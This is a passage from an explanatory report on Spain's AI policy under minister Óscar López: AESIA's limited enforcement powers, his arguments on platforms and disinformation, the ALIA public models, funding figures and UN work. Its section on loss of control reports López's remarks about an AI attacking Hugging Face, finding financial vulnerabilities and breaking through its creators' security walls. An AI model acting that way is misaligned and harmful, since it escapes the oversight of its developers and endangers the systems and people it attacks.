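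The EU's decision to postpone the high-risk requirements until December 2027 gives all these authorities time to hire and train staff. The postponement doesn't cover the original bans or the labelling duty, which already apply.

### What the authorities can enforce now

In September 2026 the news site El Plural reported in *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) that AESIA had held full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. The government had predicted the same in its reply to Congress. The AI Act's chapter on penalties began to apply in August 2025, but it depends on national rules that Spain still lacks.

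The BOE mentions AESIA's general mandate to impose penalties under national and European AI rules. But that mandate is not enough without the law on infringements and fines that the government itself considered necessary. El Plural's report that AESIA could already impose penalties is probably wrong, since the government asked parliament for that power in June.

The bill also designated AESIA and the other supervisors, which suggests that no earlier Spanish instrument had done so for the whole AI Act. The Act gives a role to the authorities that oversee regulated products, but its requirements for AI in those products don't apply until August 2028. A Spanish government could try to name the supervisors by decree, much as Ireland did by regulation, but it would still need a law for the fines.

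For now, AESIA can advise companies, train officials, publish guides and prepare the sandbox. It can ask a party to label a deepfake, but the party can refuse without risking a fine under the AI Act. The other authorities can use their existing powers under other laws. The data protection agency can fine someone who misuses a person's face or voice, the Bank of Spain can act against a bank that manages its credit risks badly, and labour inspectors can enforce employment law when an employer uses AI. The European Commission's supervision of general-purpose models does not depend on Spain.

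A later law could not fully close the gap, because the Spanish constitution forbids retroactive penalties. A person or organisation that publishes an unlabelled deepfake today could not be fined for it under a law passed next year, unless the breach was still going on when that law took effect.

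## What López has argued about AI, platforms and democracy

In early 2025 López described AI as a tool that people could use well or badly. By September 2026 he described it as a contest for power, in which two large countries and a few companies threatened everyone else's sovereignty. He still proposed much the same response, which was public rules and enough public investment for Spain to have its own technology. He took the risks more seriously in the later argument, but a government would have to do far more to act on it, and Sánchez's government did only a small part of this.

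### AI as a tool

When the cabinet approved the 2025 draft, López called AI "a very powerful tool" that could improve people's lives or attack democracy. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, he gave research on cancer and Alzheimer's and the prevention of natural disasters as examples of good uses, and spreading lies and hatred as examples of bad ones. He said AI needed governance for that reason.

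A tool can do harm even when nobody misuses it. An employer can buy hiring software in good faith and still turn away qualified women because the system learned from biased records. The AI Act addresses this by placing duties on the provider before anyone uses the system. The law López was implementing was therefore better than his argument for it, though he was speaking at a press conference, and "governance" can cover design as well as use. The comparison with a tool is weakest for systems that act on their own, which López was worrying about a year later.

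### Disinformation, platforms and the press

In February 2025, a month before the AI draft, the cabinet gave its first approval to a draft law on digital services and the media. The Catalan newspaper Segre reported that it would give the competition authority, the CNMC, new powers to apply European rules in both fields. The government wanted social networks to be more open about their algorithms, and wanted companies to fight disinformation and AI impersonation. The CNMC would also keep a register of media outlets, listing their owners and the public advertising they received.

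López got the AI Act wrong when he presented this draft. He said the Act already prohibited the use of deepfakes, and then that it required their creators to identify them as AI-generated. The Act required labels but contained no general ban. He also wanted to stop anyone's image from appearing "in any context that is not real", which, taken literally, would rule out the satire that Article 50 of the Act accommodates.

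In May 2025, at the launch of a study of AI in newsrooms, López told journalists that there is no democracy without journalism. He cited more than €120 million in public money for digitising the media industry, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Óscar López defends an Artificial Intelligence governance that protects journalism and democracy* (2025). He also said that people had to decide whether to govern AI or let it govern them.

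Critics can reasonably ask who decides what counts as disinformation. López was both a minister and a party leader campaigning in Madrid, and a politician in that position may be tempted to use the word for criticism of the government. In one of his own examples, from May 2026, he complained that the owner of a messaging network had sent all its Spanish users a message against Prime Minister Sánchez, López's boss. This is good evidence that a platform owner has a political power no newspaper has, but it does not show that the message was false.

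Reporters asked López in February 2025 whether the CNMC would define what a media outlet is. He replied that the EU already required a register and that an independent body should keep it, but he did not answer the question about the definition. His reply is a good defence of the register, which would also restrain the government by letting readers see which outlets it pays.

López also defended Sánchez's promise to ban under-16s from social media, calling it "common sense" three months later.

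### Regulation and innovation

López has consistently argued that Spain can have both rules and new technology. In October 2025 he said the way forward was to secure innovation while guaranteeing rights, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Óscar López apuesta por una gobernanza digital respetuosa con los derechos* (2025). In September 2026 he said there was no need to fear innovation and that Spain was "very well positioned" in regulation, according to El Plural's *Óscar López pone límites a la IA pero pide no tenerle miedo* (2026).

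López made a fuller case in Barcelona on 14 May 2026, in a conversation with Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who sits on the ministry's AI advisory council. He compared AI with finance before the 2008 crisis, when deregulation had let financial products get out of hand. He argued that regulation had not made banks less competitive and that the same could be true of AI. He did not want engineers to say at some future trial that AI had got out of hand too. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Óscar López defiende una alianza con las potencias medias* (2026) gives the official account.

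López conceded at the same event that the European model was "not the fastest or the cheapest", but said it was the most reliable, according to Ara's *López defends Spanish government regulations in technology* (2026). He also denied that the government was "techno-pessimistic".

The comparison with banks is more convincing about safety than about cost. A large bank can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of customers, but a start-up can't. Rules that leave established companies competitive may still keep new ones out, and most Spanish AI companies are new. The government's best response was the pilot sandbox, which included twelve systems from twelve companies and led to sixteen practical guides. The guides can help any firm, though twelve systems is a small sample.

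AMETIC (2026), Spain's digital industry association, complained instead in its agenda for 2026 to 2030 that designing policies was not enough and that the government had to carry them out effectively and urgently. López was open to this criticism because he said in May 2025 that Europe and Spain "carry the flag in regulation", when his AI law was only a draft, and Spain still has no penalties. In Barcelona, Véliz warned that even the best law has no effect if nobody respects it.

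It is still unclear whether the AI Act slows innovation. Its most demanding rules, those for high-risk systems, don't apply yet, so neither López nor his critics can point to their effects.

### A third way between the great powers

In a speech at the National Autonomous University of Mexico in early September 2026, López proposed a "third digital way" in which Europe and Latin America would work with countries such as Japan on interoperable data, open models and supercomputing. He called the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies an "alarming threat" to state sovereignty. He also wanted AI that works in Nahuatl, Mixtec, Basque and Catalan, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Óscar López* (2026).

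He had been blunter in Barcelona, where he said that without an alliance of middle powers, the global South would become a battery and an archive that enriched five powerful people.

López called his opponent in this contest "technofascism", and in Mexico he described it as the new interface of imperialism. This vocabulary probably weakens his proposal for an alliance of middle powers, which needs conservatives as well as socialists if it is to survive changes of government, including the one now under way in Spain. Few conservatives will join a project that he presents as a fight against fascism.

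A more basic problem is that Europe depends on the companies it wants to regulate. The Fundación Pablo Iglesias (2026), the Socialist party's foundation, made this point in a report calling for a third way. It argued that rules alone are not enough because a small group of mostly American corporations controls the chips, cloud services, data and models. It also argued against copying Silicon Valley late and with less money, and recommended public computing power and open models that outsiders can audit. Spain has one substantial project of that kind, a family of language models called ALIA.

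### ALIA, the public language models

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), a public research body, coordinates ALIA. It works with the universities of the Basque Country, Santiago de Compostela, Alicante and Jaén. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), by the centre's language technologies unit, describes models with 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The largest became ALIA-40b, which the government launched in January 2025.

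The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA-40b from scratch on 9.37 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in 35 European languages and 92 programming languages. More than half came from a large collection of web pages. To strengthen the languages of Spain, the team doubled the weight of text in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque in the first phase of training and halved the weight of English and computer code. Training ran on up to 2,048 Nvidia chips in the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer, according to the centre's *ALIA-40b Model Card*. Anyone can download the model, change it and use it commercially.

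The government says at least 20% of the training was in co-official languages, which normally means Catalan, Basque and Galician. The centre also counts Spanish as co-official in its model card, so the 20% may include Spanish.

A version of ALIA that can follow instructions, rather than only continue a text, came out in December 2025. By then, six centres had tried ALIA models for legal work, citizen services, emergency management and news verification (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2025)). By August 2026, the government had also reported uses in town councils, the tax agency and the Alhambra in its *Atlas de la IA en España* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026)), but it did not say how many people used them or how well they worked.

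At the launch, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA, la primera infraestructura pública, abierta y multilingüe de IA en Europa* called ALIA-40b Europe's most advanced public multilingual foundation model. The word "public" greatly narrows the comparison, because private companies build most of the strong models. In February 2025, the *Salamandra Technical Report* claimed only that its models were competitive with open models of similar size.

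In its model card for the June 2026 version, *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center doesn't guarantee robust reasoning or advanced mathematics, and it tells users to check any code the model writes. The model cannot carry out multi-step tasks on its own, and only a separate version can use other software. The leading commercial models do all of this routinely. The gap is clearly wide, although no direct comparison is known.

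The card also describes ALIA as an experimental research project. The centre provides it "as is", with no warranty that it is suitable for production use or complies with regulations. A tax agency that relies on it therefore has to do its own testing.

ALIA is less independent than the word "sovereign" suggests. It was meant to offer a third way that avoided dependence on the United States and China, but it used technology from both. The centre trained it with Nvidia's software as well as its chips. To teach the model to converse, the centre used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to write many of the example conversations and to rate competing answers. About 46% of the conversations were in English and 19% in Spanish. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *More than 1,000 people collaborate in the challenge to align ALIA* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division helped with a public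 challenge in March 2026, in which more than 1,000 people worked to make ALIA safer and less biased.

The model has some value despite this, because Spain has the finished version and can run it on its own computers. No foreign company can switch it off, raise its price or see what an official types into it. A modest model under public control may be enough for a town council that wants to answer simple questions in Galician, but Spanish companies and ministries will still need American or Chinese models for demanding work.

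### The money behind the argument

In Barcelona, López said that the government had put more than €30 billion into chip factories, leading AI companies and university chairs. Ara reported that the money came from European funds. According to the industry association DigitalES (2025), in June 2025 he had given a figure of €16 billion for investment in Spanish companies through SETT, the state's technology investment company. Official figures for what the government had done by mid-2026 are much lower.

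| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| López's total for chips, AI companies and university chairs, May 2026 | More than €30 billion |
| López's figure for SETT investment in Spanish companies, June 2025 | €16 billion |
| SETT investment in chips, frontier technology and technology companies, August 2026 | About €2.3 billion |
| 58 university chairs in AI, cybersecurity and chips | €76.7 million |
| State contribution to ALIA's development by the BSC and four universities | €8.4 million |

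SETT's investments come to about a seventh of the €16 billion, partly because governments announce the size of a fund years before they find companies to invest in. The August overview also covers AI, so it may leave out other SETT projects. But López said the €16 billion was "redefining the technological map" when most of it had apparently not yet reached any company.

The ALIA figure, from the *Resolución de 27 de marzo de 2026* (2026) in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, covers only part of the project's cost. The money goes mainly to staff at the five institutions, who prepare text and speech data, build specialised models and write tests. The supercomputer is a separate expense. Still, the amount is very small for a project that López's ministry presents as a way to reduce dependence on foreign providers. The EU recovery money behind it had to be used by June 2026, so further work probably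 depends on new funding.

López said that Sánchez had set the goal of repeating in digital technology what Spain had achieved in renewable energy. The comparison is too favourable to the digital policy, because Spain has plenty of sun and wind but has to buy the most advanced AI chips from abroad.

### Spain's positions in the EU and the UN

In September 2025 López told the OECD that Spain was "fully aligned" with the AI Act (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2025). During the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, Spain pressed for the Act to cover more. It says it led the push for both new bans, including the one on sexual deepfake tools.

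Spain's position on the other half of the deal, the delay for high-risk systems, is much less clear. In its August 2026 overview, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital claimed the bans as a Spanish success and did not mention the delay. López's speeches suggest opposition to a delay. A week after negotiators reached the deal, he said in Barcelona that the more people in AI governance learned, the more convinced they became that "we are late". But Spain had a practical reason to welcome more time, since it had no law in force and few inspectors. Neither the speeches nor this practical reason shows what Spain's negotiators argued in Brussels.

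Spain and Costa Rica led the United Nations negotiations that created an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Madrid hosted the panel's first meeting. In 2025, Spain gave €3 million to support this work, a sum its government describes as the largest voluntary national contribution to global AI governance.

In May 2026 the UN opened an AI governance laboratory near Valencia. It will compare how countries govern AI, help make their rules compatible, and write reports for the scientific panels and the General Assembly. At the opening López said AI "must serve peace" and urged governments to act now so that AI governance did not become "a mere wish", according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Óscar López anima a “actuar ahora”* (2026).

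In Mexico he went further and called for the UN to recover its role as referee. The laboratory can't fill that role, because no country or company has to follow its reports and recommendations. It may still help governments that disagree about rules to work from the same evidence, and it gives smaller countries access to expertise they could not afford alone. But €3 million and a research centre put little pressure on the countries and companies that López considers the main danger.

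### Loss of control, war and jobs

López has spoken about losing control of AI more than his early description of it as a tool would suggest. In Barcelona he referred to an AI that had discovered vulnerabilities in the financial system. In Mexico he mentioned a recent attack by an AI on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and asked whether a "wild and autonomous AI" would end up at the centre of things. Sustaita (2026), in *Ve ministro español reto de soberanía digital ante la IA*, reported him as saying that AI could even break through its own creators' security walls.

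He treated these dangers mainly as more evidence against technology companies. He noted that the Hugging Face attack had worried Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but said Altman should have reacted much earlier, to disinformation, deepfakes of children and data centres' water use. Those are real problems, but solving them would not stop an advanced system from escaping its developer's control.

In the ministry's accounts of the two speeches, López proposed no measures to address that risk, such as safety tests before release or limits on what a company may train. His bill could not have introduced them, because the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. He could still have called for them on Spain's behalf in Brussels and at the UN, as Spain did for the ban on sexual deepfakes.

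López has said little about war. Besides his remark in Valencia about peace, he said in Mexico that AI could shake enemy armies. The official accounts of those speeches include no proposal on autonomous weapons. The AI Act doesn't apply to purely military systems, so his ministry's main legal project gave him no occasion to make one.

Jobs were also missing from the accounts of López's Barcelona and Mexico City speeches, although the subject was on his ministry's agenda. In April 2026 he addressed a new group of about thirty experts at AESIA whose topics include work, women, minors and disinformation, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026). In Barcelona he listed energy, education, security, defence and privacy as areas that a few companies were now shaping, though many voters would have put employment first.
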